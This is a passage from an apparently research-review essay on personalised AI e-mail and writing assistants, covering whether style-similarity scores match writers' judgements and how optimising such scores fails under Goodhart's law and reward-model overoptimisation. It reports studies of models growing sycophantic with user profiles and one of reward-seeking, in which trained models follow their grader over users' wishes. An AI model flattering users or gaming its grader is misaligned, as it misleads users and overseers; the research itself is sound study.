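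The profile caused most of the drop in scores. With past conversations alone, every model still scored about 85 or more on keeping irrelevant details out. A store of old e-mails is more like those conversations than like a profile, so the first row probably overstates the risk for an assistant that works from the raw texts. An assistant that first condenses the texts into a description of the user is closer to the profile condition. Wang and colleagues add that human raters did not always find the answers correspondingly less useful when behaviour changed in these ways.

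A model can also invent things about the user. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) use "over-inference" to mean making claims about a user that rest on a stereotype or have no basis. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set six tasks, including choosing a birthday gift, writing the person's dating profile and describing their flat. A judge model then classified 143,616 claims. Between 35 and 49 per cent of each model's claims were over-inferences, and the average was 41.6 per cent. The rate was 27 per cent for the gift and 59 per cent for the flat. A human annotator checked a sample of 400 claims and agreed with the judge 95 per cent of the time about whether a claim was an over-inference.

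These rates are high partly because the tasks give the model too little information. Three facts aren't enough to describe a stranger's flat without inventing details, and a long history would give a model more to go on. But the dating profile is written in the user's own name, and an invented hobby there would embarrass the user. A similarity score is a poor safeguard against this unless some other part of the system checks the facts, because a sentence about an invented hobby may score as well as a true one if it uses the user's favourite words.

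### Agreement with the user

The largest fall in the table was in resistance to sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agreement sycophancy, in which a model flatters the user or agrees too readily, from perspective sycophancy, in which it leans too far towards the user's own view of a subject. Most of the evidence on user histories comes from invented users, but Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students, who sent a chatbot an average of 90 queries each.

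To measure agreement, the researchers took ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the person telling the story was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person was in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers 30 per cent of the time without any user information, and a profile summarised from the student's conversations raised that rate by 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. The raw conversations had much smaller effects on the first three models, from 2 to 12 points. For some models, long conversations with no connection to the student also increased agreement, so knowledge of the user can't be the only cause.

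For perspective sycophancy, the students rated how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. Access to their conversations alone made no significant difference. The match became closer only when the model could accurately infer a student's politics, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Wang and colleagues found that answers depended more strongly on stated preferences. When they reversed the preference in a user's profile, 94.8 per cent of the answers switched sides.

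Text in the user's own name should often argue for what she believes. But following her view is a mistake when it is out of date, or when she needs to hear that she is wrong. If she asks for help answering a complaint and her earlier e-mails always defended the company, a draft that defends it again would closely resemble them, but an apology might serve her better this time.

### When the past is the best evidence available

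Past writing can still be a useful guide, because much correspondence is routine and people in a stable role often want to do again what they did before. One participant in Yao and colleagues' study reported writing to certain groups of people in similar tones. Another always replaced the chatbot's stock opening, "I hope this message finds you well", with a personal greeting and wished that the system would remember it. Scoring drafts by their similarity to the user's past mail would favour that greeting with no need to ask the user.

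Interests are fairly stable too, at least over short periods. Jiang and colleagues followed 1,554 interests of social media users over 30 days. Users kept returning to 77 per cent of them, while 13 per cent were fading and 8 per cent were emerging. The study tracked topics, not ways of writing, and an e-mail history that covers several years leaves far more time for change.

Past behaviour also predicts future behaviour well when the circumstances are known. Kooti and colleagues used information such as two people's earlier exchanges, the volume of mail and the time of day to predict the length of replies with 71.8 per cent accuracy, more than twice that of their baseline. But what people will write may differ from what they would like to send. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), one of several studies in which writers judged text made to sound like them, offers some direct support for using past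 writing as a guide to what they want. When suggestions were adapted to writers' earlier texts, their sense of owning the result rose by about 0.43 points, and they used about 5 percentage points more of the machine's text. The paper also cautions that a person's voice often depends on the context, and may differ between an e-mail and a cover letter.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the inference from choices to preferences "an often acceptable approximation". They show that one can't tell from a history alone when the approximation fails, though for many messages a failure would do no harm. The three people with forty curt replies each would probably all be happy to confirm a meeting with "Tuesday at ten is fine". But if they had to write to a colleague whose father has died, the first might want two sincere lines and the third a full page, and an assistant couldn't tell from the forty replies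 which of them it was writing for.

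## Do people prefer the drafts that score as most like them?

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined whether writers agree with a similarity score. Each of the 81 participants picked six of eight kinds of personal writing, which included condolence letters, wedding vows, apologies, eulogies and thank-you letters. In an earlier survey, other people had named these as occasions when they most want to sound like themselves.

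For every task, participants first noted what they wanted to mention. In two tasks they then wrote the text alone. In the other four, OpenAI's model o4-mini turned their notes into a draft of about 150 words, and they spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like them. The study tested whether the score matches writers' own judgements of how much a text sounds like them. It did not test a personalised assistant, because the model saw the notes but none of the participants' earlier writing.

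### What the score and the writers made of the edits

The researchers measured similarity with LUAR, a style embedding model. They compared six such models on texts participants had written alone, and LUAR was the best at matching each person's two texts. It ranked the right author first among 81 candidates 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for guessing.

Editing brought the drafts closer to the writer's own style. On tasks where participants cared most about style, the average similarity to their unassisted writing rose from about 0.51 to 0.56. Baumler and colleagues report an overall effect of *g* = 0.55, where *g* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The drafts moved further towards the writer's own style than towards that of other participants, so the edits did more than make them generally more human. But the edited drafts were still much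 closer to machine-written text than to the writer's unassisted text (*g* = −1.43). A second style embedding gave the same result with a wider gap.

The writers didn't perceive this gap. On a five-point scale, they rated the edited drafts as more representative of their style than the unedited ones (*g* = 0.56), and as representative as their own unaided writing (*g* = 0.01, *p* = .91). The interval around the second estimate, −0.17 to 0.19, allows for only a small difference. When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 of the 81 chose editing a machine draft, 20 chose writing alone, and 3 chose using the draft unedited.

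Measured and perceived likeness were weakly correlated across the same participant's texts (*r* = 0.244, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The two shared about 6 per cent of their variation, which is the square of *r*.

### Overlooked traces or irrelevant features

Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The writers may have missed some signs of machine-written text, since people tend to know a few famous ones, such as the word "delve" or the em dash, and may overlook subtler ones. Alternatively, the writers may have judged correctly by their own standards, and the embedding may measure features of language that they don't consider part of their style.

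The edits fit either explanation. Words such as "exploring" and "guiding" were common in the machine drafts and almost absent from the unassisted texts, yet participants deleted each only twice. They also removed only 23 per cent of the em dashes. They may not have noticed these words and dashes, or may not have minded them. Some were certainly paying attention to single words, since one changed "cozy" to "comfortable" and another changed "assistance" to "help".

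One participant's edits show how the score can reward something the writer may not want. The participant added two lines to a draft, misspelling "another" as "anotjer" and leaving out the space after two of the commas. This raised the draft's similarity to the participant's own writing from 0.57 to 0.80. When the researchers corrected the slips, the similarity was only 0.70, so the slips accounted for nearly half of the gain. The participant never put a space after a comma in the unassisted texts and may prefer it that way, but few people would ask an assistant to reproduce their misspellings.

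Researchers could tell these explanations apart by showing writers the passages that make an edited text resemble machine writing, mixed with passages that don't, and asking which ones they would change. If the writers picked out the machine-like passages when they looked closely, they had overlooked them before. If they left those passages alone as often as the others, the score was measuring something they don't care about. The passages should be unlabelled, because people might reject anything they were told came from a machine. Researchers could also ask the writer's friends to tell the edited texts from the unassisted ones. If the friends could do this when the writer could not, the traces of machine writing would matter to recipients even if the writer was content.

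Baumler and colleagues also suggest pointing out the remaining traces to users, but they worry that this would amount to telling people what they sound like. In *When AI Writes for You, Can It Still Sound Like You?* (2026), an article from TRAILS, a research institute for trustworthy AI, Baumler says the automatic measures may well miss what a person finds important about their own style.

The score also compared each edited draft with only two texts that the same person had written unassisted, both for other tasks. An apology that suited the writer perfectly might still score low against a birthday speech and a letter to an old friend, because people apologise in a different register. The machine-written texts in the comparison came from the same tasks as the unassisted ones, so the difference in task probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But Baumler and colleagues accept that they may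 have underestimated how well the edited drafts captured each person's style.

Nobody received any of these texts, and the researchers had asked participants to invent the details. Someone about to read their vows aloud may edit more thoroughly than a paid volunteer writing vows for an invented partner. Participants also rated each text soon after working on it, when they knew what they had changed and might have been pleased with the result.

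### Replies based on a person's past messages

Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, ran a test similar to the first of these, but with descriptions of people's style instead of passages. Twenty employees of a large organisation exported 90 days of their work chats and meeting transcripts. A language model used these to rate each person on 92 statements from a communication questionnaire, such as "I like to talk a lot", and supported its ratings with quotations. The employees rated themselves on the same statements, then reviewed the differences alongside the evidence.

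In about 215 cases, an employee disagreed with the model about a trait and reached a clear decision. They kept their own rating in 142, chose a rating in between in 42, and adopted the model's rating in 31. One admitted underestimating how much they talked. So people sometimes misjudge their own style, as the first explanation requires, but more often they saw the evidence and still disagreed. Sometimes they had good reason to, because the model had mistaken sarcasm for sentiment or attributed other people's remarks to the host of a meeting.

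The employees then judged replies written for them in ten imaginary work situations. For each situation, they ranked three replies without knowing how they differed, and rated how well each one matched the way they would communicate. The model wrote one reply from its inferred profile of the person and short excerpts of their past behaviour, another from the person's self-ratings, and a third with no information about the person.

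| Basis of the reply | Ranked first | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred profile and excerpts | 42.5% | 3.33 |
| Self-ratings | 25.0% | 2.95 |
| No personal information | 32.5% | 3.09 |

The replies based on past behaviour did best on average, but their lead over the generic ones was small. It was statistically significant for the ratings (*p* = .045) but not for the rankings. The replies based on self-ratings did worst, which suggests that a person's description of their own style can't replace examples of it. But only the inferred profile came with excerpts, so the study can't separate the effect of the profile from that of the excerpts.

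People also differed more than the averages suggest. Ten of the 20 employees preferred the replies based on their past behaviour, four preferred the generic ones, two preferred those based on their self-ratings, and four had no clear preference. Their agreement about the replies was 0.077 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Preferences varied by situation too. Most chose the profile-based reply when a colleague questioned their approach or when they had to give a short progress report. The generic reply was the most popular for a last-minute schedule change and for planning a team celebration, where neutral wording was good enough and less risky.

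Some employees chose the generic text because the personalised one was more excited or emotional than they would be at work. One called it "the wrong personal" and said that a cheap Halloween mask that fits nobody is fine, but a mask moulded badly to one's own face is very uncomfortable. A similarity score would probably still rank the personalised text higher, because a draft that copies some of a person's habits and exaggerates others may share more with their past writing than a generic draft does.

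People could also dislike an accurate copy. The model correctly found a good deal of sentimentality and worry in one employee's messages, but the employee preferred to show less of both at work. Shang and colleagues conclude that many people would not want an average of their past behaviour to represent them. They asked about hypothetical situations in a single organisation, and they didn't calculate how similar the replies were to anyone's past writing. Their study therefore examines whether people like text based on their past behaviour, not whether a similarity score can predict which text they will like.

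### When a text feels like one's own

A writer may be happy to send a draft and still not feel that she wrote it. *Who Owns the Text?* found that personalised suggestions increased writers' feeling of ownership by about 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. In the study, 176 people wrote three professional texts: an e-mail without help, a project proposal with suggestions from GPT-4o, and a cover letter with suggestions from the same model acting as a writing coach. The model offered one sentence at a time, and only on request. For half of the participants, it first summarised a sample of their writing in five points about style, then followed those points in its suggestions.

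Ownership was about 1.0 point lower for the proposal than for the unassisted e-mail, and about 0.85 lower for the cover letter. Personalisation made up part of the loss. The 0.43 figure averages all three texts, including the e-mail, which everyone wrote without suggestions. The group averages in the paper imply a difference of roughly 0.1 points for the e-mail, 0.3 for the proposal and 0.9 for the cover letter. Most of the benefit therefore came in the cover letter, where people had to present themselves, although the coach may also have contributed. Independent raters found the texts almost equally good with or without personalisation.

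*AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect on ownership. Its 46 participants read two newspaper articles, highlighted what they thought important, and wrote an argumentative essay with suggestions from GPT-4.1. The model drew only on the participant's highlighted passages in the personalised version, and on the full articles in the other. Participants with personalised suggestions rated their ownership of the essay at 3.72 out of 7, compared with 4.80 for the others, and their autonomy at 4.39, compared with 5.38. On average, 92 per cent of the words in their essays came unchanged from the model, compared with 71 per cent for the others.

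*Who Owns the Text?* personalised how the suggestions sounded, and people only had to hand over a sample of their writing. The experiment by Qin and colleagues personalised which material the suggestions could use, but not their wording. It also gave participants a new task. Those with personalised suggestions highlighted 45 per cent of the text, compared with 5 per cent in the other group. The researchers think participants did this less to understand the articles than to supply the model with material, which the researchers call "feeding the AI". Participants with personalised suggestions did not find them any closer to their own ideas and expectations than the other group did.

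Qin and colleagues' results are therefore consistent with the finding that a familiar style helps people feel that a text is theirs, but they also show that people can choose the content of a text and still feel less like its author. In both studies, people who received personalised suggestions used more of the machine's words, but their sense of ownership rose in one study and fell in the other. So a developer who sees users accept more of the text can't tell from this whether their sense of ownership has risen or fallen.

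### Closer imitation, judged by readers

Five points about style, or a profile with a few excerpts, give a model only a rough idea of how someone writes. Training it on everything a person has published can produce a much closer imitation. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared both approaches with the work of 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. The writers and the models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The 28 writers then judged pairs of passages by others, one by a person and one by a machine, without knowing which was which. Another 516 readers with college degrees judged the pairs too.

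When the models received only instructions and 20 sample passages, the expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations. The odds ratios were 0.16 for style and 0.13 for quality, where 1 means no preference and lower values favour the human text. The researchers then trained a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The experts preferred the fine-tuned models' passages, with odds ratios of 8.16 for style and 1.87 for quality. Their estimated chance of choosing the machine's passage was 74 per cent for style and 58 per cent for quality. For the other readers, the estimates were 80 and 70 per cent.

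This is good evidence that close imitation can please readers, but none of the 30 authors judged the passages, so it doesn't show that they would like imitations of their own writing.

Readers may also have liked the passages for reasons other than their resemblance to a particular author. Training on the books removed many of the habits typical of machine writing. A detection program recognised 97 per cent of the passages written from instructions, but only 3 per cent of those from the trained models. The experts had tended to reject the passages that looked most like machine text, partly because of their clichés. The imitated authors were also exceptionally good writers, so a model that came closer to their style would often write better. A model trained on an office worker's sent mail would not have this advantage.

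In *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), an interview published by the University of Michigan's School of Information, Dhillon distinguishes writing well from capturing a particular author's voice. For example, the model failed to capture the novelist Tony Tulathimutte's abrupt changes of tone and internet slang, even when its prose was fluent. Dhillon thinks one reason was the small number of books available for training. Across the 30 authors, however, the amount of training text had almost no relation to how often readers preferred the model's writing.

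The successful passages shared little wording with what the authors had really written, with ROUGE-L scores between 0.16 and 0.23. Chakrabarty and colleagues calculated these scores to check that the models had not copied, and don't report them for the human imitations, so it's unclear whether the preferred passages had the higher overlap. But readers could evidently find an imitation convincing when its word overlap was low.

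### How good a measure the score is

Of these studies, only the one by Baumler and colleagues compared a similarity score with the writers' own judgement. The edited drafts scored as more like the writer than the unedited ones, and the writers agreed, which supports using the score for large differences averaged over many texts. But a correlation of 0.244 is much too weak for the score to pick out the text that a particular person will find most like their own writing.

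In the same study, perceived likeness correlated strongly, at 0.774, with how willing people said they were to use a text for its purpose. The researchers deliberately chose tasks where style matters, so the correlation may be weaker for a message about a delivery date. They don't report how the LUAR score itself correlated with willingness to use a text. If the score were related to willingness only through perceived likeness, that correlation would be about 0.244 × 0.774 = 0.19, but the two reported correlations are compatible with anything from about −0.43 to 0.80. The researchers have published their data, so others could calculate the actual figure.

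None of the five studies used a similarity score to select drafts or reward a model in training. Baumler and colleagues' participants edited by their own judgement. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their models on the authors' books but did not reward them for a high similarity score. The correlation of 0.244 therefore describes texts that nobody had optimised for a high score. It could be quite different among drafts that a program picked from dozens because they scored highest.

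## Why does optimising an imperfect score differ from merely reporting it?

If a developer only reports an inaccurate similarity score, the score is misleading but doesn't change the text the user receives. Once the developer uses the score to choose drafts or train a model, its errors affect that text and no longer average out. Among ordinary drafts, the score is too high for some and too low for others, but the draft with the highest score is probably one whose score is too high.

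*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

### Four mechanisms

Regressional Goodhart comes from chance errors in the score. A draft may score highly because it suits the user or because it happens to contain a word that was common in last year's mail, and selecting for a high score selects for both. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this mechanism unavoidable, since every inexact measure has some error.

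Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to texts unlike those for which the proxy worked. Suppose the user often writes "no worries", and drafts that use the phrase once sound more like her than drafts without it. The rule "more is better" works for ordinary drafts, but not for one with "no worries" in every sentence. Sometimes such a rule fails because it is a simplification, and what it leaves out matters only at the extremes. In other cases the relationship between the proxy and what it measures changes beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

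Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy, or something that influences it, but the goal does not change with it. In the user's old e-mails, a question about the recipient's family may appear mostly in warm, well-judged messages, because knowing someone well leads her both to ask the question and to judge the message well. If an assistant adds the question to a letter to a stranger, the letter resembles her past mail more closely but is no better judged. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters test scores without changing what the pupils have learned.

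Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. If companies choose writing assistants by a published similarity score, the sellers have a reason to raise that score as cheaply as possible. The standard example is a story from colonial India, where the authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The adversary can use any of the other three mechanisms.

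### Choosing the best of 16 drafts

A small calculation shows how much a user can expect to gain when chance error is the only problem. Suppose a model writes 16 drafts, and both the score and the target follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) across such drafts. Both are measured in standard deviations from their averages. The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If score and target correlate at *r* and are jointly normal, a draft with a score of *z* has an expected target value of *r* × *z*. Choosing the top draft therefore brings an expected gain of

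1.77 × *r*.

With a perfect measure, *r* is 1 and the user gains the full 1.77. Baumler and colleagues found a correlation of 0.244 between a similarity score and writers' own sense of likeness. At that value of *r*, the user gains 0.43. A developer who treated the score as a perfect measure would expect about four times as much.

Each extra draft helps less than the one before. At the same correlation, the expected gain is 0.25 with 4 drafts and 0.50 with 32, and going from 16 to 32 adds only about 0.07. Under these assumptions, the top-scoring of 16 drafts of a single message would still be worse than an average draft about one time in three.

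The true gain could well be smaller, because 16 drafts of one message differ from each other much less than the texts used to measure that correlation, and likeness is only part of what the user wants.

Even so, this mechanism alone causes disappointment rather than harm. As long as *r* is positive, a higher score means a higher expected value of the target, no matter how many drafts the developer adds. Multiplying every score by *r* would give a realistic forecast but wouldn't change which draft is chosen. The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* therefore suggests that regressional Goodhart is just unavoidable error and that the law is really about things going unexpectedly wrong, though it grants that people may underestimate the size of the loss. A higher score can make the user worse off only if at least one assumption in the example fails.

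### Rare but very large errors

One assumption was that errors follow a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examine what happens without it. They write the measure as

M = G + error,

where G is the true value of an option, and ask what happens to G as one keeps only options with higher and higher M. The answer depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur.

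If the errors are normally distributed, an error at least four standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 32,000 draws. If G is normal too, it keeps rising as selection gets stricter. The correlation between M and G among the selected options falls towards zero, but extremely slowly.

A power law has a much heavier tail. In one case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, doubling the size of a large error makes it only about six times rarer. In that case, G is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the errors are independent of it. As selection gets stricter, the average G of the selected drafts first rises, then falls sharply, and finally returns to the average for unselected drafts. This happens because at very high values of M, nearly all of the excess is error, which carries no information about G. On average, the user then does no better or worse than with a randomly chosen draft.

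For errors of this kind, they derive a rough limit on how selective one should be. Keeping a smaller share of the options than √(1/*r*² − 1), where *r* is the correlation between M and G before selection, can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is the top 49 per cent. Taking the best of 16 drafts keeps roughly the top 6 per cent, so staying within the limit would require a correlation of about 0.998. The limit doesn't apply to normal errors, and if G has a heavier tail than the error, M remains an excellent guide even at the extremes.

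The results can be much worse if the errors depend on G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of G, but extreme errors are more likely when G is low. Selecting for high M then lowers G without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study cases where the goal and the error in the measure are related. When the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising as selection on the measure gets stronger. Their formula implies that any positive correlation between goal and measure is enough for this. In their example with heavy-tailed errors, large errors tend to accompany a low goal, and selection pushes the goal down to its minimum. A somewhat lighter tail makes the goal fall faster there, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine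 how much damage to expect.

Most similarity scores can't produce the unlimited errors in these theorems. Cosine similarity, ROUGE and the probability that the user wrote a text never exceed 1. But some related measures have no upper limit, such as the log odds that the user wrote the text. A bounded score can also behave much like a heavy-tailed one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a bounded quantity as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well within its range.

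Suppose ordinary drafts have an average similarity of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.03, but one draft in a thousand mostly repeats an old e-mail and scores 0.95. That is 15 standard deviations above average, which would practically never happen with a normal distribution. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 drafts would pick such a copy about 1.6 per cent of the time, and choosing from 1,000 drafts would do so 63 per cent of the time. A repeated old e-mail is usually a bad answer to today's message, so the score is most wrong for drafts that serve the user badly. The user could then do worse than with a random draft, even though the score never exceeds 1.

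El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a more general reason for concern. The error is M − G, the score minus the true value, so if M has a ceiling but G can be very low, the worst options have the largest errors. An e-mail that insults an important customer, for example, has a very low value for the user, whatever the scale of the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this part of their argument speculative, and it doesn't show that such e-mails would often get high scores.

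Existing tests of tails cover other kinds of score. Kwa and colleagues examined the rewards that two general-purpose reward models gave to 30,000 random sequences of tokens (words or parts of words) and to 16,000 texts written by a language model. The results mostly looked light-tailed, although one set was ambiguous. A developer could run the same check on a similarity score by generating thousands of drafts for one message, plotting their scores and reading the top-scoring ones.

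### Wanted features that the score leaves out

Optimisation can also do harm when the score measures likeness without error. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who values several features of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. More of any feature is better for the person, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. They prove that if the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level.

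That needn't be a disaster, because the lowest level may be tolerable. Their main theorem gives conditions under which the person's well-being eventually falls below any chosen level. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, an omitted feature must be able to fall far enough, and the machine must continue until the proxy reaches its maximum or grows without limit. The theorem then holds for any method of optimisation. In their example, a recommendation system has four valued qualities but optimises only advertising revenue and the quality of engagement. Overall value rises at first, then falls as the system reduces the diversity of content and the well-being of the community to increase the two qualities it optimises.

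An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen in an e-mail. Let *v* be how much a draft sounds like the user and *t* how tactful it is. The draft's value to her is *v* + *t*, and the message's limited length keeps *v*² + *t*² to at most 100. Suppose a program optimises only *v*.

| Stage | *v* (voice) | *t* (tact) | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 4 | 8 | 12 |
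| No more room in the message | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Highest value | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Highest score | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose a program revises a user's e-mail refusing a request, to make it score higher on similarity to her past writing. At first, the program replaces stiff machine wording with her own phrases, and she loses nothing. Once the e-mail has no room left, extra phrases displace the sentences that soften the refusal. The score rises at every stage, but the final e-mail is worse than the first draft.

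Similarity scores meet some of the theorem's assumptions. They leave out features the user wants, such as tact towards the recipient or the correct address of the user's office. Some of these features conflict with similarity, for example when all the user's old refusals were blunt and she now wants to be gentle. But many changes improve the style without sacrificing any of these features, such as replacing a stock greeting with her usual one.

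The assumption that the proxy always rises with more of a measured feature fits similarity scores less well. A score based on average sentence length, for example, is best when the draft matches the user's average, and gets worse if the sentences become even shorter. Such a score discourages exaggeration, but it still doesn't measure tact.

The comparison text and the method of optimisation also matter. If the user's real e-mail was tactful, a draft that closely matches it will probably be tactful too, so comparing drafts with a held-out text indirectly rewards some of the features the score doesn't measure. Comparing them with the user's whole history does this much less. Best-of-n selection can choose only among drafts the model would have written anyway, and a competent model will make most of them reasonably polite. Training can make previously rare kinds of draft common, so it can come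 closer to the extreme that the theorem describes.

### How the target changes as optimisation increases

To compare a little optimisation with a lot, researchers measure how far it has moved the model's outputs. The usual measure is the KL divergence, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. If *Q(x)* is the probability that the original model writes text *x*, and *P(x)* the probability after optimisation, the divergence is

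KL = Σ *P(x)* ln(*P(x)* / *Q(x)*),

summed over all possible texts. It is zero if nothing has changed. If a model used to write warm and curt refusals equally often and now writes warm ones 90 per cent of the time, with no other change, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

For best-of-n selection, the usual formula for the divergence from the unselected outputs is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives 1.84 for 16 drafts and 3.17 for 64. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an upper bound. Because the formula grows logarithmically, even a very large number of drafts moves the outputs only moderately.

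*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used this measure to trace how the true reward changes during optimisation. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on up to 90,000 of these labels to predict which answer the gold model would score higher. They then optimised against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Over-optimisation means continuing to optimise after the target, here the gold reward, stops improving.

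With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under best-of-n selection followed the curve

R = *d*(*a* − *bd*).

The constant *a* sets how quickly the reward rises at first, and *b* sets how strongly it bends down. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data with up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

With invented constants *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the true reward peaks at *d* = 5 and falls back to zero at *d* = 10. But reaching *d* = 5 by best-of-n selection would take about 200 billion drafts, and 16 drafts reach only *d* = 1.35, where the reward is still rising. If *b* were 0.5, the reward would peak at about 6 drafts, and with about 150 the user would be no better off than with one. So whether it is safe to choose among 16 drafts depends on constants that Gao and colleagues measured for reward models, not for similarity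 scores.

Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed a different curve:

R = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*).

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, it peaks at *d* = 2.7 and returns to zero at *d* = 7.4. The two methods have different constants, so these numbers don't show that reinforcement learning is safer. In the experiments, reinforcement learning needed a larger KL divergence than best-of-n selection both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. They also think the formula fails for very small *d*, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

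The proxy models with more parameters or more training data gave better results and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the later decline mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length when it no longer helps. They didn't expect their models to be able to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

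The gold model was itself a stand-in, so the experiment doesn't measure any difference between its scores and what people want. That difference matters a great deal in personalised writing. A similar experiment that used a better measure of likeness as its gold standard would show where a score diverges from likeness, but it wouldn't show where users want to send something less like their past writing.

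### Results from later work

Some developers limit over-optimisation by penalising KL divergence during training. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when the reward has a heavy tail. A model could write its usual texts almost all the time and, very rarely, a text with an enormous reward. The average reward would be huge, even though the KL divergence was close to zero and the texts were on average no more useful than before. A score with a maximum of 1 rules out this particular failure. If the score runs from 0 to 1, for example, changing one text in a thousand can raise the average by at most 0.001. When errors are light-tailed and independent of the target, weakening the penalty can lead to ever better results, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent.

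Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extended the work of Gao and colleagues by asking how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(ln *m*, K),

where *m* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds ln *m*, further optimisation brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation, and the developer needs more data to go further. But data helps slowly. By this formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by a factor of only about 1.4.

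Tests of the prediction used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. The square root of ln *m* explained between 95 and 99 per cent of the variation in the best gold reward. The theory assumes that the true values of the answers are independent and normally distributed, and the tests didn't use human judgements or train the model that writes the answers. A similarity score usually isn't trained on comparisons of drafts, so a developer can't simply use the number of a user's old e-mails as *m*.

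Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers can't know in advance where optimisation will become harmful, because nobody has a mathematical description of the difference between the proxy and what people intend. They call for a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI. Nobody has such a description for personalised writing either, but a developer of an e-mail assistant can show users drafts at increasing levels of optimisation and watch for the point where users begin to like the drafts less. The possible damage is also much smaller than in the loss-of-control scenarios that Maier and colleagues worry about.

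Optimisation can also change what a model aims for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please its grader, the program or person that assigns the reward. A model that does what its grader rewards may simply believe that the user wants the same thing, so the researchers trained versions of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents that described the grader as preferring one thing and the users or developers another. The versions came from different stages of a single training run without safety training, and the later ones followed the grader's preference more often.

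A model that has learned to aim for a high score from its grader may try ways of getting one that the developer never rewarded in training, which goes beyond the mechanisms in Gao and colleagues' experiment. That experiment didn't involve personalised writing or similarity scores. A model trained to imitate one user might learn only her habits. But if it learned to satisfy the scoring program instead, information about how that program works could change its drafts even when the user's wishes stayed the same.

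## Which texts win when similarity is maximised?

When a program keeps only the highest-scoring drafts, the text that reaches the user depends on how the score works. A score may average over the user's whole history, use only the closest old text, or estimate who wrote the draft, and each method can rank a different draft first. The three examples that follow are invented. Real scores are messier, and a real model can't always write the text that a formula would rank first.

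### A blend, a copy or an exaggeration

Suppose half of a user's e-mails are chatty notes to colleagues and half are formal letters to clients, and a style embedding represents the two registers as perpendicular vectors. Each draft is scored by its average cosine similarity to all her past messages. A perfect note has a similarity of 1 to the notes and 0 to the letters, so it averages 0.50, as does a perfect letter. A draft midway between the registers is at 45 degrees to both and averages 0.71. Maximising the score therefore produces a draft in a style she never uses, which is too formal for her colleagues and too casual for her clients.

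This follows from the formula. If every embedding has length 1, the average similarity of a draft *d* to *N* past texts *h* is

(1/*N*) Σ *d* · *h* = *d* · *m*,

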